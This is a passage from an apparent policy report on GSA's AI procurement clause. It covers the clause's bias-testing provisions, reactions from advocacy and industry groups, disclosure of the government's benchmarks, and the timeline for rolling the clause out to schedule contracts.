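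Public-interest groups focused on the "unbiased AI principles", meant to stop vendors from building ideological judgments into their models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn raised them in a joint letter. GSA removed the list of principles and now requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to make models accurate and objective, rather than to "ensure" compliance. Contractors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

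Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement but thought officials could still use it to pressure vendors.

Their concern is also a reason to publish the government's tests. Under the March draft, GSA did not have to disclose its benchmarks, and the June draft required disclosure only when the government used a finding of bias against a contractor. Secrecy helps keep test questions out of models' training data, but it also makes it difficult to tell whether officials suspended a model for giving false answers or for giving answers they disliked. GSA could reduce this doubt by publishing its scoring rules and a sample of the questions.

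Industry remains divided about the result. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but told Will that several provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, liked the definition of "government usage context", which closely resembles a test she proposed in July. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had used the comments to clarify contractors' duties and make the clause more commercially workable.

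### How far the clause has spread

Contracting officers could put the clause in new contracts as soon as GSA released it, and had to use it from 19 October. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts through an update called Refresh 34, due on 6 November, having already postponed it from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32 and then to Refresh 34. It is unclear whether GSA met the November date.

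GSA applies an update of this kind to existing schedule contracts through a mass modification, an amendment it sends to all affected contractors. A company can decline it, but Bradley warned in the spring that GSA rarely grants exceptions and may refuse to extend the contract of a company that has not accepted. Until a company accepts, its older contract may still have the seller's terms on testing and disclosure, so an agency that wants to share results should check the contract it is ordering from.

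The class deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another public comment period. GSA has not announced the dates. A separate proposal, listed in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026) as FAR Case 2026-001, would revise FAR Part 39, the governmentwide rules on buying information technology. GSA's clause is part of its supplement to those rules, so GSA may have to adjust the clause again. The formal rulemaking would be a good opportunity to ask for an explicit right to publish test results, with an exception for the vendor's trade secrets.
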